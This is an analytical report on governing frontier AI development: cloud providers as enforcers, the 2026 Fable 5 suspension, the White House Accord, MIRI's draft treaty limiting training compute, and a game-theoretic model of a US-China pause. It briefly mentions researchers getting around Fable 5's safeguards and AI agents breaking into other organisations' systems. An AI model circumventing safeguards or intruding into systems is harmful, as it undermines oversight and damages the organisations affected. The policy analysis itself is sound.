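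Even an independent provider has a financial reason to hide a customer's violation. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting out 29,000 H100s for a 100-day run brings in about $139 million. If half of that is profit and a provider that hides the run has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed roughly $350 million to make hiding it unprofitable. Losing access to new chips could be a larger penalty than that. The American rule of November 2026 on rented compute already relies on providers' fear of losing access, although its test is where customers come from rather than what they train.

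### Nineteen days without a model

In June 2026, the United States showed how quickly a government can direct a company. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic. On 12 June, BIS, the American export control agency, ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a restricted model, Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality that fast, so it suspended both models for everyone.

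Anthropic argued that other available models could do what the researchers had shown. It regained permission on 1 July to offer Fable 5 worldwide, after agreeing privately to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

The episode supports regime theory's assumption that governments can direct companies, at least when the company and the government are in the same country. The result also depended on what the company could technically do, since an order about foreigners cut off Americans too because Anthropic had no tool to separate the two groups. Foreign governments had no part in the decision, though their citizens and companies lost access. A regime that used companies as enforcers would have to decide in advance who could give such orders.

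### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, after a series of break-ins by AI agents into other organisations' systems, President Trump and executives of six American companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon are two of the largest cloud providers, so the Accord leaves out companies that would be important intermediaries.

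The one-page Accord describes four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an external auditor should assess it independently. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. None of these layers limits the size or speed of training.

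Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Connor Martin used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US government, and by law those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. He applied the same test to the Accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. In the Accord, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and Martin objects that nobody can prove a breach of such a sentence. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards and best practices.

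National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the Accord contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The Accord also does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. A company could hire a lenient auditor, give it a narrow task and still claim compliance. The security association can at least expel a member, but the Accord has no procedure for deciding that a signatory has failed to comply.

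The companies have since made more definite promises. They met officials on 3 December and agreed to set up the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first meeting of each board committee by then. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by the deadline, which is more than they could check in September, but they may still learn little about the quality of the audit.

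The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Congress is already considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, with many of the same elements. The Accord would have served as a draft the regulated companies had already agreed to if the bill passed, but they could also cite it as a reason no law was needed if the bill failed.

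### Companies that ask for a slower pace

Some of the signatories had already called for more than the Accord contains. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and put more into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

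The companies face their own prisoner's dilemma, since a developer that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to the others. A private agreement would have no penalties for violators, while a government could fine them.

An American company that makes such an agreement also risks a lawsuit. Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to compete less. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. They accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. Crowell & Moring thinks the regular meetings under the Accord could raise the same legal problem.

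Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, wanted the government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. There is a precedent in the US Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. Either route would let the American companies coordinate, but neither would restrain Chinese developers, and the American companies might cite fear of those developers as a reason not to slow down.

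The companies' support is hard to evaluate. A developer gives up nothing by endorsing a slower pace before anyone has proposed a specific limit, and the present leaders could gain from a limit that stopped others from catching up. A company's support would be more credible if it accepted a threshold that ruled out a training run it had already planned.

### Should companies have a vote?

Companies have knowledge that is essential to a regime. Engineers who have run a cluster of 50,000 chips can say which records are easy to falsify and which inspections would interrupt work for no benefit. Companies also control the machines directly, and could stop a job long before a foreign ministry had read a report about it. Both are good reasons to involve companies, but neither requires giving them a vote. The chemical industry shared its knowledge by advising governments and opening its plants for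 trials. A government can legally require a cloud provider to stop a job, as BIS required Anthropic to act within hours.

A better argument for giving companies a vote is that governments may need their consent. In Putnam's terms, companies influence which agreements can win approval at home, so a treaty they oppose may never pass the legislature. A vote might commit them to the result. Yet American chemical companies campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention without having a vote on it. Negotiators had met many of their concerns, and the convention's trade restrictions would have hurt them if the United States had stayed out. Governments that want AI developers' consent may do better to offer them protection for trade secrets and the same limits on their competitors than to offer them a vote.

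The danger of capture grows with the companies' power over the rules. Officials who depend on an industry for expertise may come to share its view of the problem. Large developers might also favour expensive rules because these burden smaller competitors more. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $200 million spends 25%. Defenders of company membership can reply that capture also happens through private lobbying, and that membership at least puts the companies' positions on record. Governments could also provide this openness by publishing the advice they receive.

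Small companies already have less of a voice. In August 2026 the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes resentment among the companies left out. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had warned that, if the framework stayed secret, companies that weren't briefed might have to decide whether to join without reading it.

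An international body would have the same inequality among countries. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so giving individual companies votes would in effect give those two countries' industries extra weight. The ILO avoids this by giving every country the same number of employers' votes. A compute body that did the same would fill most of its industry seats from countries with no frontier developer, and the votes would no longer secure the frontier developers' consent.

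A company also cannot promise that its government will admit inspectors, license exports or leave the rules unchanged after an election. States could sign the treaty while companies signed parallel contracts with the international agency, agreeing to send it records and suspend suspicious computing jobs. This would save time because the agency would not have to send every request through a government. But the contracts would work only as long as national law allowed them. For example, if a cloud provider's customers include its own country's defence ministry, the government can order the provider to leave the ministry out of its reports.

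## A draft treaty to halt the growth of frontier training

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty that would limit training runs. The company leaders who called for a slower pace in September 2026 did not agree on a limit. The treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

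### What members would give up

The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the government would have to notify an international body in advance and give it supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody can withdraw those that are already public.

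The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. That is less than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it. They compare the ban with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap warships they already had.

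The draft treaty would require any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, assuming a low-precision number format that doubles the chips' speed. At the slower speed used for the other examples here, the same chips would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴.

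A limit on computation alone would not stop progress, because developers could get more from each operation. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading developers employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

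### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council would run the treaty. The United States and China would be its only members at first, though it could admit others. Every decision would need unanimous agreement. The council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would write the technical rules and coordinate inspections. In an emergency the head could lower the training thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

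Only council members would have to pay towards the regular budget, which makes them resemble the small group that Snidal thought could replace a single dominant state. In return for paying, they would control the rules. Other members could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but the council could change their obligations without their consent.

The division differs from the nuclear treaty's because the training ban would also apply to the two leading powers. A Dutch or Indian government would have more reason to resent how the council could change the rule than the rule itself.

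The consensus requirement causes a more serious problem in enforcement. Any member could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the council agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory, and either could block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The Security Council's permanent members have the same protection in nuclear cases.

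As a partial remedy, the technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned, and each would run its own verification programme using its own intelligence services. Each could then find a violation by the other without a vote, although it would have no right to enter the suspected site. Negotiators could bar an accused government from voting on its own case, if both governments would accept that.

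### Membership, Taiwan and the way out

A state would join the draft treaty by accepting its obligations, including the inspection of its chips. The draft has no separate article on accession, no entrance test and no minimum number of members. Purchases of AI chips would carry a presumption of approval for members and a presumption of denial for outsiders.

Members would also need the technical body's permission to sell outsiders ordinary processors made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which include the main chips in modern phones and laptops. A country that stayed out could therefore lose access to much more than AI. It could still rent monitored computing power from members, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could withdraw that too. They also propose economic sanctions against states that remained reluctant to join.

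The treaty would restrict chipmaking machines more tightly than chips. Even a sale between two members would need the council's consensus, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. The United States could therefore block sales of Dutch machines to China's SMIC, and China could block sales of them to Taiwan's TSMC.

Taiwan is difficult to include because China claims it. Scher and colleagues propose copying an arrangement from nuclear safeguards. Taiwan does not belong to the nuclear treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and international inspectors visit its facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. A similar agreement could cover visits to chip factories but would be less likely to settle who controls their supplies. Taiwan would have no seat on the council, and China could use its veto over new machines to influence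 the island's most important industry.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the nuclear treaty. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This requirement responds directly to the case of North Korea, which left the nuclear treaty and kept its plutonium plant. But a government leaving in order to train a forbidden model would have little reason to comply. The treaty text omits stronger options suggested in the commentary, such as shutdown switches that the United States and China would install in each other's clusters.

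### Rounding up the chips

Governments would begin with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could break the limit soonest.

| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 |
| Over 100 | Day 100 |
| Over 16 | End of year 2 |

This timetable comes from an appendix and conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to gather every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared sites. The appendix is probably more realistic. Large data centres could stay in place and privately owned, while owners of small clusters would move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

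Each government would search its own territory for chips, using sales records, electricity data and interviews with people who build data centres. Other governments would check its work with satellites, inspections and reports from whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Chinese authorities would have to find and declare these chips, whose export the United States had prohibited.

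Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.

Once the chips were in place, monitors would have to distinguish training from inference. They could take the measurements that cloud providers can already make, and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the connections between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

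### Force without a vote

The most drastic article would allow any member to use force against a state or company developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, including non-member states and companies based in them. The member would need "credible evidence" but no permission, and could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre.

Members would have to treat force as a last resort and, except in emergencies, try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first. They could not use force to take territory or change a government, and would have to stop once the threat ended. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards.

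This article avoids the paralysis a veto can cause, but it lets each government judge the evidence for itself. Its legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues cite Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A non-member would also not have promised to refrain from retaliating.

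Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, although inspectors lost access to the enrichment plants as a result. The treaty could make such a loss of access more likely, because its register of chips would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues also favor gathering chips in a few places because they would be easier to disable there. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, that would make a government that feared attack hesitate to gather them.

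A government might also break the treaty openly, for example by expelling the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, and a million chips would take three days. Other members would know of the violation immediately, but they would have only until the run finished to respond. They might be able to stop a small country in that time, but to stop the United States or China they would have to attack a nuclear-armed state.

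Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. If governments destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The researchers rejected this option because it would also end the safe use of existing models.

### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

To test whether such a treaty is enforceable, Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips inspectors know about, tracking new ones, and finding undeclared ones.

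Koopmanschap and Barten consider the known chips manageable, since an inspector who can't tell what a data centre is doing can have its power cut off. They consider new chips manageable while only a few companies can make them, because governments could halt production at those companies' factories if tracking failed. Both tasks remain possible when the clusters that matter get smaller. These conclusions concern only technical feasibility and assume that governments let the inspectors do their job. They leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

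Finding hidden chips gets harder as clusters shrink. Epoch AI has identified the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Governments could do better, because Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites. The estimate that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, comes from a single study. In that study, a program examined satellite images and recognised every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may have better methods, but warn that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government actively hid it.

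The treaty's limit is 16 chips, while the clusters that satellites reliably reveal have 10,000. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could violate the ban on training in about three days, and one of 100 could do it in less than ten months. Ten thousand chips are 0.05% of the world's stock, so a search that found 99.95% of the world's chips could still miss enough for a serious violation.

Scher and colleagues rely mainly on sales records, inspections and informants to find small clusters. They rate satellite images as useless for finding 100 chips, and accept that even smaller clusters may be "quite difficult" to find.

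How much this gap matters depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. If it needs 10²⁶ FLOP, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would take almost eight years to train one. The same cluster would be a serious threat if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough.

### From 29,000 chips to 13

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho's group credited the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with a sevenfold reduction in compute by itself.

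More recent estimates vary widely. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Later that year Aaron Scher, the treaty's first author, argued in a tentative blog post that the compute needed to match an existing model might be falling 60-fold a year. Also in 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured improvement between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If they are right, progress has been slower for small models. That would make the treaty easier to enforce, since inspectors are most likely to miss small clusters.

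Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls to a third each year.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 120 |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10²² | 13 |

After one year, the cluster would be slightly too small for satellites to detect reliably. By the fifth year, the run would fall below the ban's threshold, and inspectors could lawfully approve it unless the council had lowered that threshold. By the seventh year, a developer could do the run on unmonitored chips.

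The requirement would fall below 16 chips in less than two years at Scher's 60-fold rate, and in about five and a half years at Amodei's. If the restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 1.5 times a year, the fall would take more than 18 years. The ban on research therefore determines how long the ban on training can work. The research ban is also harder to verify. Scher and colleagues expect governments to notice large secret projects, but admit that a new approach to AI might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

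### Monitoring equipment that is not ready

Chips that reported their own use would reduce the need for inspectors. Of the 20 hardware mechanisms Ansari assessed, the most useful for a treaty are the least developed. Inspectors can already visit data centres, and cloud companies keep records of chip use. A chip could soon prove roughly where it is by exchanging timed signals with a few dozen trusted servers, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million over several years.

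Three more powerful mechanisms still need research: meters that count a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches. H100s have counters that record operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, so they would be weak evidence if a chip's owner were determined to cheat. Nobody has built a prototype of a system in which several governments must approve a training run before the chips will start it.

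Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop metering, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic. They think governments that had already located existing chips could refit them within one or two years of developing the technology. In the meantime, the treaty would depend on inspectors in the data centres.

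If the compute requirement fell to a third of its previous level each year, it would be about 420 times lower after five and a half years. The new chips would still be valuable then, because they could report their use even in small clusters. But they would not help find old chips that a government had failed to declare.

### Would everyone else follow?

Scher and colleagues assume that if the United States and China both became convinced of the danger, the two countries could bring in nearly every other country. The paper's authors think an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The two powers would therefore need to persuade the rest of the world to join them or stop it from catching up.

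Nuclear history partly supports this approach. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and almost every country eventually joined. But China and France joined only in 1992, and four countries with nuclear weapons are still outside it. Joint sanctions helped bring Iran to a deal but did not stop North Korea.

The nuclear treaty could survive a few exceptions, but the drafters of the AI treaty say a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal. Suppose 20 other countries could train a dangerous model, and each had an independent 95% chance of joining and complying. The chance that all 20 would do so is only 36%. Fewer countries have the necessary compute today, but the number will grow as the amount required falls.

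The two powers would have leverage that the nuclear superpowers lacked, because most countries can't make advanced chips and could lose access to them. That leverage would be strong over buyers but weaker over the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies the two powers need and which would begin without a seat on the council. Russia would also be a hard case, because it has nuclear weapons and, being under Western chip sanctions already, has less to lose by staying out. The assumption is plausible for most countries, but the treaty would need it to hold for all the dangerous ones.

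### The objections from the Hoover Institution

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former American energy official, doubts that any such treaty could work. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution, he criticises attempts to restrain AI development worldwide. He does not mention MIRI's draft, which appeared seven months earlier and anticipates much of his argument.

He argues first that nobody could verify compliance. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and rare materials, while models are files that anyone can copy, built with published methods on chips that anyone can buy. He says that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented machines looks just like running a weather forecast, and that someone with a credit card and a cloud account could build a capable system.

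Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training still needs thousands of specialised chips. Koonin's own example supports this. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy about 1,800 H100s for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the customer would pay nearly $9 million, and the cloud provider would have the billing records. Koonin's objection is much stronger for privately owned clusters of a few hundred chips or fewer, and it will apply to more dangerous models as training requires less compute.

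His second objection is that governments keep agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice. AI brings military power, so he expects the temptation to cheat to grow. Open societies would comply visibly while authoritarian ones could pretend to, so the treaty would hold back the wrong countries. He recommends that the United States stay at the frontier and seek narrow agreements, for example against AI designed to develop biological weapons.

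The MIRI researchers answer that no government has an interest in building a system that would kill its own people, so leaders who understood this would not see restraint as a sacrifice. This reply changes the payoffs of the game instead of showing that governments will cooperate under the present ones, and it works only if leaders accept the premise. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. To address the asymmetry Koonin describes, they propose putting American inspectors in Chinese data centres. That would help with declared sites, but finding a secret military project would still depend largely on spies and informants.

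Finally, Koonin argues that a halt would make people give up the prospect of better medicine, higher crop yields and faster economic growth, whereas most countries lost little by renouncing nuclear weapons. He doubts that any government could resist pressure from doctors, farmers and software developers for long.

The treaty would preserve some of these benefits. People could keep using existing models, and research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. The technical body could also exempt medical systems and self-driving cars from the training limits. But the public would lose whatever better general-purpose models could have offered. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss but think it is justified to avoid even a 10% chance of extinction. A voter who thinks the chance is one in a million would disagree, and a twenty-year halt would have to remain in force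 through five American presidential elections.

### A gradual route to an urgent treaty

The political support for a treaty does not yet exist, so Scher and colleagues describe a possible route to one in six stages, as a scenario rather than a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on vital infrastructure. The two governments would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems and data centres, and notify each other of large training runs. In the third stage they would test verification methods and negotiate limits.

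The full treaty would be the fourth stage. Governments would use the time it gained to work on making superintelligence safe and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. In the last stage, they would put the solutions into practice and allow the development of superintelligence.

The early stages require little of governments and would be useful even if the treaty never followed. For example, a government that had already exchanged data-centre locations with its rival would have a basis for judging a later declaration. But the stages have no dates, and the drafters' arguments suggest that a slow approach could defeat the treaty's purpose, because each year of delay puts more chips into the world and lets algorithms improve.

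Delay could also make the treaty's main rule insufficient. The limits apply to training because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up AI research much by themselves. Once a model can do this, inspectors would also have to check what people use it for, which would be more intrusive than counting operations.

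## The bargain between the United States and China

MIRI's draft treaty would work only if the American and Chinese governments both came to fear superintelligence enough to stop. They might also agree to a pause simply because each preferred a joint pause to a race. But each would then have to expect the other to keep the agreement, or expect to detect a violation in time.

### A pause from 2035 to 2040

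In July 2026 a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, published Plan A, a scenario for a bargain between the United States and China. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the aim is to spread the last stage of development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

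The United States and China reach their agreement in 2029. Companies continue to develop AI slowly until 2035, when their systems match the top human experts. Frontier development then stops for five years. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters. Research becomes transparent, so a new method cannot stay secret for long.

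Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that would let each country take its time without fearing that the other was cutting corners. According to Semafor, people who want faster development have dismissed the idea that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity. Even governments that accepted the danger would need to know whether inspectors could discover a secret programme before it succeeded. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan built a model to answer that question.

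### What each country stands to gain

In Gan's model, a leader and a follower each decide whether to pause or continue developing AI. A country's payoff is 1 for surviving, plus a share of another 4 for control over how the world uses AI. The two countries split the 4 evenly if they make the same choice, and if only one develops, it gets all 4. Gan sets the probability of a catastrophe that destroys everything at 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops and 40% if both do. Developing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

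| What a country does | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Advances while the other waits | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Pauses, as does the other | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Races, as does the other | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both countries would race.

Inspections change the calculation because a country that discovers cheating can restart its own programme. Both countries then race, and each gets a payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the cheated country would get only 0.6 if it kept waiting.

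### The price of deterrence

Gan measures monitoring by the number of findings a month that it would produce, on average, while a violation was under way. If that number is *m* and a finding is useful only within *w* months, a violator escapes with probability e^(−*mw*). It gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating does not pay as long as

3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

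The chance of escape must therefore be no higher than 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or about 68%, which means that *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. Gan assumes that a follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. At the start of the pause, deterrence therefore requires at least 0.383 ÷ 12 = 0.0319 findings a month, or an average of one every 31 months. At that rate, inspectors have a 32% chance of detecting the violation before the follower catches up.

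Monitoring also costs money, and governments can refuse to pay. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. Gan assumes that each unit of monitoring costs 27, so neither government would pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. At the start, the monitoring needed is well below that limit, so an agreement is possible.

### Why the agreement expires

The 12-month figure assumes that a follower does some research of its own and copies the rest from the leader, closing about a tenth of the gap each month. Copying supplies 81% of its progress at first, but there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. A follower that starts six months behind therefore takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

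Companies would keep installing chips during the pause, if only to serve their customers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the same secret programme would have twice the research capacity if it began a year later. The follower would be no closer to the leader in the meantime, but it could catch up faster once it started to cheat.

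| Months since the pause began | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both governments would rather race than pay for enough inspectors. The agreement stops being worthwhile 18.9 months into the pause, when the response window falls to 6.89 months (0.383 ÷ 0.0556), but Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

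How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, governments would pay for twice as much of it, and the shortest workable window would be 3.45 months. The agreement would last until month 31.8 of the three-year pause in Gan's example, by which time the scheduled restart would come before a secret programme could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, governments would pay for at most 0.0278 findings a month, which is less than they need on the first day, so they would never begin.

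A delay in responding would also shorten the agreement, to 10.9 months if a government needed two months to restart its programme after a finding. A leader that had sent its researchers home and rented its chips to customers might well need that long.

Gan also considers requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In his example, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cooperation more valuable and extends the agreement to month 25.5. A more direct remedy would be to stop installing new chips. The response window would then stay at a year or more, because a later secret programme would have no more compute than an early one. Governments would have to restrain chipmakers and cloud companies as well as developers, and deny customers new capacity for years.

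### How much depends on the numbers

The payoffs are assumptions, and Gan says there is no evidence on which to base the values he gives to survival and control. Small changes in the payoffs can reverse the result. If an unanswered breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2, deterrence at the start would require 0.0578 findings a month, slightly more than either government would pay for.

A race also remains an equilibrium even after both governments accept inspections. If each expects the other to cheat, each does better by cheating too, because pausing would risk the payoff of 0.6 that a country gets when it pauses and the other cheats. Inspections make cooperation possible, but each government must still expect the other to cooperate.

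Deterrence in the model provides only weak safety. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would still escape detection 68% of the time at the start. A public that feared extinction would be unlikely to accept that risk. Reducing it to 10% would require monitoring that produces 0.192 findings a month, about three and a half times the rate the two governments would pay for.

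Gan also has to assume that temporarily overtaking the other country is valuable in itself. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader while the leader is stopped, but the leader restarts after three years and still reaches the final level first. The follower would gain only if it could use its temporary lead, for instance to disable the leader's data centres.

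The model's only players are two governments. A company that wanted to resume training might lobby against the agreement or move staff abroad, and a third country that kept working would eventually reach the level at which the other two had stopped. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out what inspectors might reveal to an attacker, the danger that Coe and Vaynman think makes arms control rare. Under his formula, if opening its sites reduced each country's security by 0.7, 0.8 of the gain from cooperation would remain, enough for 0.0296 findings a month, and the agreement could not begin.

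### Six months behind, or eighteen

Gan takes the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. This supports the assumption, although the estimate is almost a year old and covers only released models. President Trump has claimed a longer lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but he gave no measurement.

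The catch-up time is less certain than the lag. Gan's follower relies so heavily on copying that its own research only matches what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. That seems low for China, which has several strong developers. If a follower six months behind kept pace through its own research alone, it would catch up with a leader that had stopped advancing in 6.0 months. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Both times are shorter than the 6.89 months that an agreement requires at Gan's assumed cost. At half that cost, either would be long enough for an agreement to start.

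American chip controls might therefore help an agreement by keeping China's compute low and the response window long, but a larger lead also gives the leader less reason to agree. Suppose the American government believed that a race would give it all the control over AI, while a joint pause would leave it with half. A race would then be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2 to it, only 0.3 less than cooperation. It would accept the burden of inspections only up to a rate of 0.011 findings a month, a third of the rate needed to deter the follower. If it also thought a race carried only a 20% risk, racing would be worth 3.2, and it would refuse a pause even if inspections imposed no burden.

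In Gan's model, a follower that expects to lose the race is more tempted to cheat on a joint pause, because the pause preserves the leader's larger share of control. If the leader could expect 60% of control instead of half, the agreement would end after 2.9 months.

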